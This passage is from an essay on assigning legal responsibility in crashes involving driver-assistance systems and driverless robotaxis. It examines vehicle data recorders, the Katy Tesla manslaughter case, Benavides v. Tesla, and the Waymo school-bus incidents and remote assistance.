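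Supporters reply that compensation and punishment have different purposes. The injured cyclist needs the same operation whether or not the harm was intended, so her compensation should not wait for a search through the company's emails. Intent can be considered later, when a jury weighs punitive damages or a prosecutor weighs charges. Insurance is another reason to leave intent out of the decision on compensation. California law does not let an insurer cover a loss that the insured caused wilfully, so a victim who proves intent against a company with little money of its own may not be paid.

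However, the second stage cannot be optional. Suppose a company saves $2 million a year in journey time by having its fleet make rolling stops, and pays $1 million a year to the people injured as a result. If it only has to pay compensation, it can afford to continue. A punitive award, a fine or the loss of its permit would change that calculation, and courts and regulators should give heavy weight to a deliberate choice when they decide on these sanctions.

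Reserving the question of intent for punishment also creates a practical problem, because someone still has to find the evidence. A cyclist who can win with a video and a legal presumption has little reason to fight for internal documents, and if the company settles early, those documents may stay private. The EU's disclosure duty doesn't solve this, since it covers only the evidence her claim needs. It took a criminal investigation to trace Volkswagen's deception to its managers. Unless regulators and prosecutors have the power and money to investigate driving software in the same way, a company's deliberate choice could be mistaken for an ordinary defect.

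## Whether vehicle records can show who acted

The evidence that distinguishes a deliberate choice from a fault or a slip is often stored in the vehicle. A modern car can keep several records of the same crash, but they cover different things and different people control them.

### Four kinds of record

An event data recorder is usually part of the module that fires the airbags. Automated-driving data storage (DSSAD) holds a dated list of events, such as the system switching on or signalling a person to take over. Telemetry is data the car sends to its manufacturer over the mobile network. Some cars also have a camera that films the driver.

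| Record | What it captures | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, accelerator, brake, seat belts and airbags for some seconds around the crash | Permanently if the airbags fire; a later event may overwrite a minor one | Anyone with the car, a commercial reading tool and legal authority |
| DSSAD | When the system was on, off, overridden or asking for a takeover, and often why | Until newer entries fill the memory | Depends on national law |
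| Telemetry | Whatever the manufacturer chose, sometimes including video and the software's decisions | As long as the manufacturer keeps it | The manufacturer, and others with its help or a court order |
| Cabin video | The driver's face, hands or eyes | From no storage at all to months on a fleet's servers | The owner, the manufacturer or the fleet company |

An investigator usually needs more than one kind of record. An event data recorder can show that the accelerator was down without showing what the software was doing, and an entry in the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) can show that the software was on without giving the car's speed. In the Tempe crash, the best evidence of Rafaela Vasquez's inattention came from the camera pointed at her.

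### What the rules require

American law does not require carmakers to install event data recorders, though nearly all do. If a car has one, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations requires it to record the speed, the accelerator or throttle position and whether the brake was on, twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. Recording steering is optional, and none of the required data shows whether driver assistance was engaged. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, with a first compliance date of September 2027.

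Part 563 also requires manufacturers to make a reading tool commercially available. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in the recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. To retrieve them, anyone else needs consent, a court's authority or another permitted ground, such as a federal safety investigation. The Act covers only the recorder, so it gives the owner no rights over a copy of the same measurements that the car has sent to its manufacturer.

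The United Nations has separate rules for the two on-board records. Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders in cars and vans. Regulation No. 157, on motorway lane-keeping, also requires a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The car must log each time the lane-keeping system switches on or off, each demand that the driver take over, each emergency manoeuvre and each collision it detects. If the driver switches the system off, the entry must show whether they pressed the off button or overrode the system with the steering wheel, brake or accelerator.

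The wider UN rules of June 2026 also provide for on-board storage of automated-driving data and require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety incidents. But the rules do not cover driver assistance systems, which were involved in Katy and in most of the disputes that have reached court so far.

The European Union has required event data recorders in new types of car and van since July 2022 and in all new cars and vans since July 2024. Regulation 2019/2144 forbids the recorder to store the last digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that would identify the owner. It allows national authorities to obtain the data only for accident research and analysis. An investigator who removes the recorder from a wreck will still know whose car it was. Whether a court may use the data against the driver depends on national law.

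German law is more favorable to claimants. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act requires cars with highly or fully automated functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a fault occurs. After a crash, the car's keeper must arrange for an injured person to receive the data if she needs them for her claim. The data are normally kept for six months, or for three years if the car was in an accident.

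China has required event data recorders in new passenger cars since 2022. A second mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, covers data recording for automated driving and took effect for newly approved vehicle types in January 2026.

### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, Michael Butler, 44, was delivering food in a 2025 Tesla Model 3 with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" engaged. Martha Avila, 76, was in her family's home at the end of a residential street. Covering Katy's *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home* sets out the sequence in the criminal complaint:

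1. After a delivery, Butler switched the system on again, and it drove through the neighbourhood.
2. Near a stop sign he pressed the accelerator, and the car carried on through the junction.
3. On Rose Hollow Lane, where the limit is 30 mph, the system signalled left and began to steer towards his next delivery.
4. The accelerator went down again. The steering wheel straightened, and the car continued towards the dead end.
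5. The pedal stayed on the floor for about six seconds. The car reached about 73 mph, hit a kerb, took off and went through the brick front of the house.

The brake had not been on at any time in the last minute. Investigators found no mechanical failure, stuck pedal or misplaced floor mat.

A recorder that met only the current federal minimum would have captured the last five of those six seconds and missed both the stop sign and the abandoned turn. Investigators knew about both events because Butler let them download the car's data, which included dashboard video and steering inputs.

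Even with these records, reporters' accounts of the court papers differ on how long the pedal was fully pressed. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reports that the pedal reached 100% "within six seconds", not that it stayed there for six seconds. A driver who keeps the pedal fully pressed for six seconds has much longer to notice a mistake than one who fully presses it only at the end of that time.

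Butler's account also varied. He first told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on a highway. He later told paramedics that he remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and he told medical staff that he had put the car in self-driving mode and "passed out". He denied feeling ill that day or having a history of fainting or seizures. The hospital found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs.

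On 22 June, before any public agency had given its account, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way, and that the pedal was still down after the crash (Engadget, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026). Transport Topics noted that he provided no evidence. On 15 July the NTSB used data recovered from the car to confirm that the pedal was fully pressed and that the car was going faster than 70 mph. This shows that Tesla had described the data accurately. Covering Katy called it independent corroboration, but both accounts presumably rely on the same sensors in the same car, and Tesla is a party to the NTSB's investigation.

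Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, and he was held on a $150,000 bond. He had not entered a plea by mid-July and was due in court again in August, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB has not determined a probable cause yet. NHTSA has opened a special crash investigation, and The Next Web (2026) expected the agency to read the event data recorder separately.

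Avila's family had sued Butler and Tesla within a week of her death. Fox 26 Houston's *Katy Tesla crash* (2026) lists claims including negligence, gross negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The family alleges that the car either failed to recognise the end of the street or suffered "sudden unintended acceleration", and seeks punitive damages. After the arrest, the family's lawyers said the charge did not change their approach and that they would obtain the crash data and analyse it themselves.

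The pedal data make the unintended-acceleration claim hard to prove, but they do not necessarily defeat the rest of the suit. A jury could accept that Butler pressed the pedal and still ask why the car did not prevent him from reaching 73 mph while heading towards a house.

### What "overridden" means

Engadget took the NTSB's finding to mean that pressing the accelerator had disabled the system. According to the investigator who wrote the complaint, however, pressing it gives the driver control of the speed, while the software keeps control of the steering and the route.

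Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* says that pressing the accelerator in Tesla's older Autopilot overrode the cruise control but not the automatic steering, emergency braking or collision warning. According to the post, the newer system probably doesn't work exactly the same way, but the word "overridden" is still at least somewhat misleading.

It therefore matters who straightened the steering wheel. If the software did, perhaps because the car was now going too fast for the turn, the movement isn't evidence of whether Butler was awake. If Butler did, the car's steering sensors should have registered the force of his hands, which would be strong evidence that he was awake.

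### What the pedal reading leaves open

The data, together with the inspection, are good proof that the accelerator was down. Three explanations for it remain.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits | Evidence that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| He meant to speed | He had pressed the accelerator at the stop sign and had searched online for "Tesla fsd too timid" | The street was a dead end, and he never braked |
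| He mistook the accelerator for the brake | Full pressure with no braking, continuing after the impact | He had used the accelerator moments earlier, and the pressure rose gradually |
| He lost consciousness | His own account, the lack of braking, and the pressure after the impact | The hospital found no cause, and he seems to have been awake at the stop sign |

None of the evidence in the last column is decisive. Hospitals often find no trace of an ordinary faint. A leg going slack might press a pedal gradually, and drivers who hit the wrong pedal often push harder when the car fails to slow. The searches suggest that Butler found the system too cautious, which would explain why he sped up but hardly why he kept going towards a brick wall. Video of his face in those last seconds would be better evidence than any of these.

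More than one of these explanations could be true. Butler might have pressed the accelerator on purpose to speed the car up, then panicked when he saw the houses and stamped on the wrong pedal. A jury could find him reckless because of the first press, even if the last few seconds were a mistake.

The manslaughter charge reflects these limits, since prosecutors do not have to show that Butler wanted to hit the house. But they still have to prove recklessness, and a pedal sensor reading cannot show by itself that he was conscious.

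### Proving intent without the software

On 2 January 2023, Dharmesh Patel drove his family's Tesla off a cliff road at Devil's Slide, south of San Francisco. The car fell about 250 feet, but he, his wife and their two young children all survived. Prosecutors alleged that he intended to kill. The California Highway Patrol said early on that driver assistance did not appear to have been a factor.

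The evidence of intent came mostly from people. Patel's wife told rescuers that he was depressed and had driven off deliberately. Other motorists saw no sign of braking. Patel said there was a problem with a tyre. Prosecutors charged him with three counts of attempted murder, which in California requires an intent to kill.

Doctors later testified that he had suffered from severe depression with psychotic delusions, including a fear that someone would harm his children. In 2024 a judge admitted him to a two-year mental-health treatment programme instead of sending the case to trial, so no jury decided what he had intended. But his wife's statement was a kind of evidence that no vehicle recorder contains. The Katy case has no comparable statement because Butler was alone.

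The facts in the trial of Nicole Linton, a nurse, are closer to those in Katy, though she was driving an ordinary Mercedes herself. In August 2022 she drove through a red light in Los Angeles, and five people and an unborn child died in the crash. Her airbag module recorded 122 mph five seconds before the crash and 130 mph at impact, with no braking, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Nicole Linton murder trial*.

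Her lawyers accepted the recorder's reading but disputed what it meant, saying that she had suffered a seizure. A neurologist described a seizure that would have stiffened her body and made her lose awareness, which could explain the acceleration if her rigid leg was on the pedal (Infobae's *Mató a cinco personas al chocar a 210 km/h en Los Ángeles* (2026)).

Prosecutors responded that Linton had steered precisely along the road as her speed rose, which they argued an unconscious driver could not do (Fox 11 Los Angeles, *Nicole Linton found guilty of second-degree murder in Windsor Hills crash*). They also presented her anger at her co-workers and an earlier episode in which, while off her medication for bipolar disorder, she had allegedly run red lights at 100 mph. The earlier episode was relevant to what she knew about the danger. The jury took about three hours to convict her of six murders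 (Los Angeles Times, *Nurse convicted of murder in high-speed South L.A. car wreck*, 2026). In December 2026 the judge postponed her sentencing after a defence motion under California's Racial Justice Act (Peters, *Families react after judge delays Nicole Linton's sentencing*, 2026).

Driver assistance weakens the steering argument. If software keeps a car in its lane while the driver's foot is on the accelerator, the car will follow a curve whether he is acting deliberately or is unconscious. Prosecutors would then need evidence that he applied force to the wheel himself, or would have to rely on motive, medical records and video.

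### Claims of sudden acceleration

Drivers have long told courts and regulators that their car accelerated by itself. By August 2010 NHTSA had read the recorders of 58 Toyotas after crashes blamed on such acceleration, and 35 showed no braking. In 2021 it refused to open a defect investigation into similar complaints about Tesla, which covered about 200 crashes. In the cases where it had data, it found that the drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

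A driver can object that the recorder is not independent evidence, because it usually stores data from the car's own electronics. An electronic fault that opened the throttle might, in principle, also produce a false pedal reading. Modern accelerators have two position sensors, and the car should cut power if they disagree, so a false reading is unlikely, though a fault in the software that processes the sensor signals could still cause one.

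Physical evidence can answer the objection better than more data from the same system. After a driver in Seoul killed nine people in July 2024 and blamed his car, the recorder showed heavy pressure on the accelerator and none on the brake. Forensic examiners also found the pattern of the accelerator pedal on the sole of his right shoe. That mark showed only where his foot was, not what he intended, and a court convicted him of negligence the following year.

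Recorder data can also correct a report that nobody was driving. After a Tesla crash near Houston in April 2021 killed two men, local officials said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB's laboratory repaired the burnt recorder and found that both front seats had been occupied, with the accelerator pressed as far as 98.8% (The Verge Today (2021)).

### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla was held liable in *Benavides* even though the driver had his foot on the accelerator. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, and when he bent down to look for it, the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. A young couple were standing beside the Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt.

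Because McGee had his foot on the accelerator, the cruise control would not brake, though the automatic steering stayed on. He settled with the victims. Their lawyers argued at trial that Tesla had misled him about what Autopilot could do and had let it run on a road it wasn't suited to.

The best evidence of what the car had been doing was a file that Tesla calls a "collision snapshot", with video, sensor readings and Autopilot data. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) describes its history, drawing on the news site Electrek's reading of the trial transcripts:

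- Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent the file to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy.
- When a police investigator asked for data, a Tesla lawyer told him what to write in his request. He received call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot.
- Police took the car's computer to a Tesla service centre, where technicians said that the data were corrupted.
- Tesla later told the plaintiffs that the file did not exist.
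- The plaintiffs' forensic experts gained access to the car's computer and found metadata showing that it had created the file and sent it to Tesla. The company then admitted that it had the file.

Techdirt treats Tesla's handling of the data as deliberate obstruction. Tesla's trial lawyer has called it clumsy but denied that the company hid anything, and the verdict was about the product, not the missing file. A company can lose track of one file among millions. Still, the plaintiffs learned of the file only because they had the car's computer and could pay experts to examine it. A family without either would probably have had to accept Tesla's answer.

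The plaintiffs' lawyer told the jury that the snapshot showed Autopilot was engaged and McGee's hands were off the wheel. According to Electrek, the data also showed that the car's map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted, but the system stayed on and did not tell McGee to take over. An ordinary event data recorder would have captured McGee's foot on the accelerator but almost nothing about Tesla's part in the crash.

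In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists the awards as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensatory damages. Before the trial, Tesla refused to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025).

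Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Both positions are consistent with McGee having pressed the accelerator, and the two sides disagree about why he thought he could look away while his foot was on it.

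The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is normally three times the compensation (凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026)). If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million, which would cut the $200 million punitive award by $72 million. If it multiplies the full $129 million, the limit would be well above $200 million and would not reduce the award.

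Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

### Systems that switch off before impact

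Checking whether the system was on when the car crashed is the simplest way to use a record, but it is a poor test of who acted because the system may have switched off just before impact. In June 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for about eight seconds on average.

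A car at 60 mph covers about 27 metres in a second. If its automated system disengages a second before a crash, a record of only the system's status at impact would make it appear that the person was in control, even though the software had steered for nearly the whole approach. Uber's system in Tempe disengaged just before the impact.

Some critics suspect that manufacturers design their systems to switch off just before a crash in order to escape blame. NHTSA did not find that, and there are more ordinary explanations. The software may disengage when it encounters something it cannot handle, or the driver may look up and grab the wheel. According to a Houston driver's lawsuit, she disengaged the system in August 2025 when her Cybertruck failed to follow a bend on an overpass, but "it was too late" to avoid the concrete barrier (Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Cybertruck Crash on Texas Overpass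 Sparks $1M Lawsuit Over Driver-Assist System*). If she is right, her attempt to prevent the crash is the reason the record will show that the system was off.

Regulators and companies deal with the problem by including crashes in which the system was on shortly before impact. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged in the 30 seconds before impact. Tesla counts a crash as an Autopilot crash in its safety statistics if the system was on within five seconds of impact. These windows are useful for collecting cases but not for assigning responsibility. If a driver switches the system off, drives by hand for 25 seconds and then hits a tree, NHTSA may receive a report, but the software probably had nothing to do with the crash.

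An investigator needs to know who controlled the steering and who controlled the speed at each moment, why control changed, and how much time was left when it did. The DSSAD entries that Regulation 157 requires provide some of this information, including the reason for each deactivation. American law requires nothing comparable for driver assistance.

### Access to the data

One argument for independent access is that the manufacturer is often a defendant. In *Benavides*, Tesla held the only complete copy of the evidence against it. In Katy, it could publish its interpretation of the data within three days, while the dead woman's family were still preparing to request them. Tesla's interpretation proved accurate, but the family could not have known that at the time.

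Vehicle records are most needed when the driver has died. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Tesla Model S hit a fire engine in California. His family said he had believed the car could drive itself. Yeniçağ's *Tesla'dan otopilot davasında sürpriz karar* (2026) reports that telemetry showed he had switched on Autopilot 12 minutes before the crash. Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. The company settled without admitting liability, so no jury tested either account.

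Legal Reader argues that Florida should make sure vehicle and system data survive a crash and that injured people have meaningful access to them. Preservation is more urgent, because a court can order a company to hand over data later only if the data still exist.

Manufacturers reply that the data contain trade secrets. When The Washington Post sued for crash details that NHTSA had withheld, Tesla argued in 2025 that publication would help competitors judge how well its systems perform. That may be a reason not to publish everything, but it is a weak reason to withhold the data from a court, since judges in patent and product cases routinely let experts examine secret material on condition that they keep it confidential.

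The privacy objection is more serious. A car's records can show where somebody sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and cabin video is even more intrusive. Manufacturers do not always protect this data. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had passed around private recordings from customers' cars, and the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against General Motors for selling drivers' data. But these cases are as much a reason not to leave the data with manufacturers as a reason not to let a court see it.

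Drivers also have reason to limit access to the data, because prosecutors may use it to convict them. A Florida appeal court held in *State v. Worsham* (2017) that police normally need a warrant to download data from a car's recorder. Butler consented to the download, and the results became central to the case against him.

A narrow rule would meet most of these objections. After a death or serious injury, the manufacturer would have to preserve all the data the car sent covering, say, the minute before the crash, and lodge a sealed copy with a public body. The driver, the injured person and the police could each apply to a court to open it. The rule would expose little of anyone's private life, and neither side could lose the evidence or publish only the helpful part. The rule would also have to make the manufacturer explain its file formats, as European courts will soon be able to do, because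 the other side could make little use of a log that only the manufacturer can decode.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let users of connected products, including cars, obtain the data those products generate and share it with others. That would help a driver like McGee or Butler check what the manufacturer says about him. The Act gives no direct right to the data to a pedestrian or someone inside her own home. An empty robotaxi may have no such user to request the data, and the company that runs it also holds the logs of any remote assistance.

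## Who could reach and change a driverless vehicle's behaviour

An empty robotaxi has no driver to brake, so people can control it only remotely. They may be able to send it guidance, move it, keep it off certain roads or rewrite its software. A remote worker can respond to a request for guidance in seconds, but a company may need weeks to correct the software.

| Question | Time needed to take effect | Evidence |
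|---|---|---|
| Could anyone advise the vehicle? | Seconds | The vehicle's request, the reply, and a recording of what the remote worker saw |
| Could anyone move or stop it remotely? | Seconds, but often only at walking pace | Logs of remote commands, and the speed limits built into the system |
| Could anyone restrict where or when it ran? | Probably hours or days | Maps, operating rules, complaints, and records of the company's decisions |
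| Who maintained it? | Between trips | Service records and logs of sensor faults |
| Who could change its software? | Days or weeks | Version numbers, release dates and test results |
| Could an outsider have got in? | Depends on the access gained | Login records, and a comparison of the software with the official release |

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), part of an inquiry into Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, asked when each vehicle requested help. It also asked for video of any remote assistance, the exact software version and every relevant change since March 2020, and for an explanation of how Waymo decides to ground vehicles or restrict where they run.

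### Remote driving and remote assistance

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle over a data link. A remote assistance agent only supplies information or advice, and the automated driving system decides how to move. The agent is a little like a passenger who tells the driver that the road is clear on the left. The passenger may be careless, but the driver still chooses whether to pull out.

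In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote workers. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff cannot drive them remotely (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody answers a request for help, the lorry is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Tesla gives its staff more power. It told the senator in a letter that they can take direct control of a vehicle as a last resort, but only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped vehicle to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but it told the senator that it had never used the tool outside training.

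These powers are meant for rescuing a stranded vehicle and would not prevent a crash at ordinary speed. Waymo's agents wait in a pool until a vehicle sends a request. They do not watch the vehicles, so an agent could hardly be at fault for missing a danger that no vehicle had sent a request about.

Even when a vehicle requests help, the reply may come too late in an emergency. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's American centres and 250 to those abroad. At 35 mph, a car travels between two and four metres in that time. The agent must also look at the scene and answer, and if that takes five seconds, the car travels about 78 metres in the meantime. Waymo accepts that agents cannot help with collision avoidance, which it leaves to the software.

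Agents can be more useful after a collision. According to the NTSB, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 after the Santa Monica collision and later gave the robotaxi directions to move to the kerb.

### The school bus in Austin

A wrong answer can endanger people even when the vehicle is stationary. At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, which are folding stop signs. The road had no central divider, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait.

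NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. An empty Waymo Jaguar, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the other westbound lane.
3. The Jaguar sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time heading east.
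5. An agent in Novi answered "No".
6. The Jaguar drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account in March. It was also examining similar incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and it later added another from 25 March (Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*).

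To test whether the agent's wrong answer caused the violation, engineers would need to replay the encounter with the answer changed to "Yes", and again with no answer. If the Jaguar stays put in both replays, the agent's "No" caused the violation. If it drives on in both, the fault lies in the software. The replay with no answer matters because Waymo says its system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies.

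### Earlier incidents and the recall

Waymo had already changed its software to stop its vehicles from passing school buses. The dates below come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo issues a software release that changes how its vehicles predict other road users' behaviour; wide deployment follows in mid-September |
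| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee orders an urgent update |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches every affected vehicle |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report about an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a robotaxi that came out of a side street on 22 September, stopped beside a bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off.

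Waymo attributed the problem to the way it had designed its vehicles to keep clear of buses and other priority vehicles. After the August release, it said, a robotaxi waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The later update gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing its path.

Only people with access to the software, not remote agents, could have corrected this behaviour. They took 56 days from the first known event to the last vehicle's update, including 18 days after the committee's decision. They did not need anyone's permission, because Waymo owns every vehicle.

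The fault may not explain all the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, but the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November, some of which may not have led to a citation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any Atlanta incidents that happened before it. The Jaguar on East Oltorf Street already had the update, and its query suggests that the software had low confidence in its reading of the bus's signals.

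NHTSA returned to the problem in November 2026 with an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. It aims to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents (The Straits Times).

### Restricting where and when vehicles run

A company can also keep its vehicles away from a danger they cannot yet handle. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were being picked up and dropped off. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, saying its software fixes were sufficient, although the district had reported five more incidents that month (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

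Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the vehicles or kept them away from buses, whose positions are available in tracking apps. A later recall shows that Waymo could impose such restrictions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's vehicles could slow for a flooded lane on a faster road but fail to stop. Waymo limited operations in bad weather and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA).

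Waymo argues that its vehicles behave better around school buses than people do. Its safety chief said they safely pass thousands of school buses every week and mentioned that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year (CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Settling the disagreement would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both groups. NHTSA has asked Waymo for its number of encounters.

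Even a favourable comparison would not fully answer the district. Once Waymo knew that its vehicles were still passing buses after the update, the question was whether the serious risk to children justified a pause of a few hours a day, which would have meant some lost fares and longer waits for passengers. Waymo's refusal is better evidence about its state of mind than anything the agent in Michigan did, although Waymo may sincerely have believed that the update had made the remaining risk very small.

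### The agent, the software and the company

Under a status test, the agent is largely irrelevant, because in Texas the company receives the ticket whoever answered the vehicle's question.

A control test applies to the agent. The agent had notice from the question that something needed checking, had no need to hurry because the Jaguar was stationary, and might have kept it there by answering "Yes". What the agent could see remains unknown. If the video clearly showed two extended stop arms, the answer was careless. If a passing car blocked the view, or the interface showed only a still image taken between flashes of the lights, much of the fault belongs to whoever designed the interface.

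The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* raises two other possibilities, but neither is very convincing. One is that a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. The arms were still out when the Jaguar drove past, so even an image a second or two old would probably have shown them. The other is that the agent lacked an American driving licence. The office found that Waymo's overseas agents need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan.

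If the Jaguar had killed a child, one wrong answer during a long shift probably would not have been enough to convict the agent of criminally negligent homicide. An agent who was watching television, as Rafaela Vasquez was in Tempe, would have a much weaker defence.

The software's behaviour looks cautious up to the moment it received the answer. It stopped before any other vehicle and asked for help, which a vehicle optimising only for speed would have been unlikely to do. The earlier fault was different because the software drove on deliberately, though its aim was to clear the way for the bus. An investigator could confirm that aim with a counterfactual query that tests whether the vehicle would still have moved if it had not classed itself as an obstruction.

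Waymo designed the question, trained the agent and decided how much one "No" should count. All seven companies assured Markey's office that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, and the office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The criticism is fair, but while software can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, it is much harder to program it to reject an answer it requested because the sensor data were unclear. A safer design might require two agents to agree before a vehicle passes a possible school bus, or make the vehicle wait until the bus leaves.

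Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, but that does not help Waymo if the standard is a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

### What the Senate inquiry found

The answers to the 14 questions in Markey's letters give the best public comparison of remote assistance so far, although the office that compiled them is critical of the industry.

| Company | Where its agents work | One-way delay disclosed |
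|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | None |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds on average, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 in the other direction |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | None |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 within the United States, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst |

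No federal standard sets a maximum delay. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no equivalent figure for remote assistance, where a delay that short hardly matters if the question is about a parked bus.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), or about one for every 43 vehicles. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, but its specialists in collisions and other emergencies all work in the United States.

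Every company refused to disclose how often its agents intervene. Waymo called the raw number "not material" to understanding its system's performance, and May Mobility said such figures could mislead because companies count differently. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. Those are shares of an unknown total, so they do not show whether remote interactions have become more or less frequent.

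Waymo's other figures set a loose upper limit on how often its vehicles get advice. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the company says it provides more than 400,000 trips in that time. If no agent is ever idle, that leaves at most about 106 seconds of agent time per trip on average. If each exchange takes 15 seconds, the vehicles could be getting advice anywhere from almost never to about seven times a trip.

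The missing figure for how often vehicles request human help matters for responsibility. If a fleet depends on human answers many times an hour, the company should foresee that some will be wrong and design for those errors. If requests are rare, agents may become complacent or lack practice. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote workers.

### Control over the risk

Jerrold Soh, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, has a broader idea of control that would cover all these kinds of access. In *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Soh argues that courts held drivers liable for crashes because drivers controlled the vehicle, and that the same principle works when nobody is driving.

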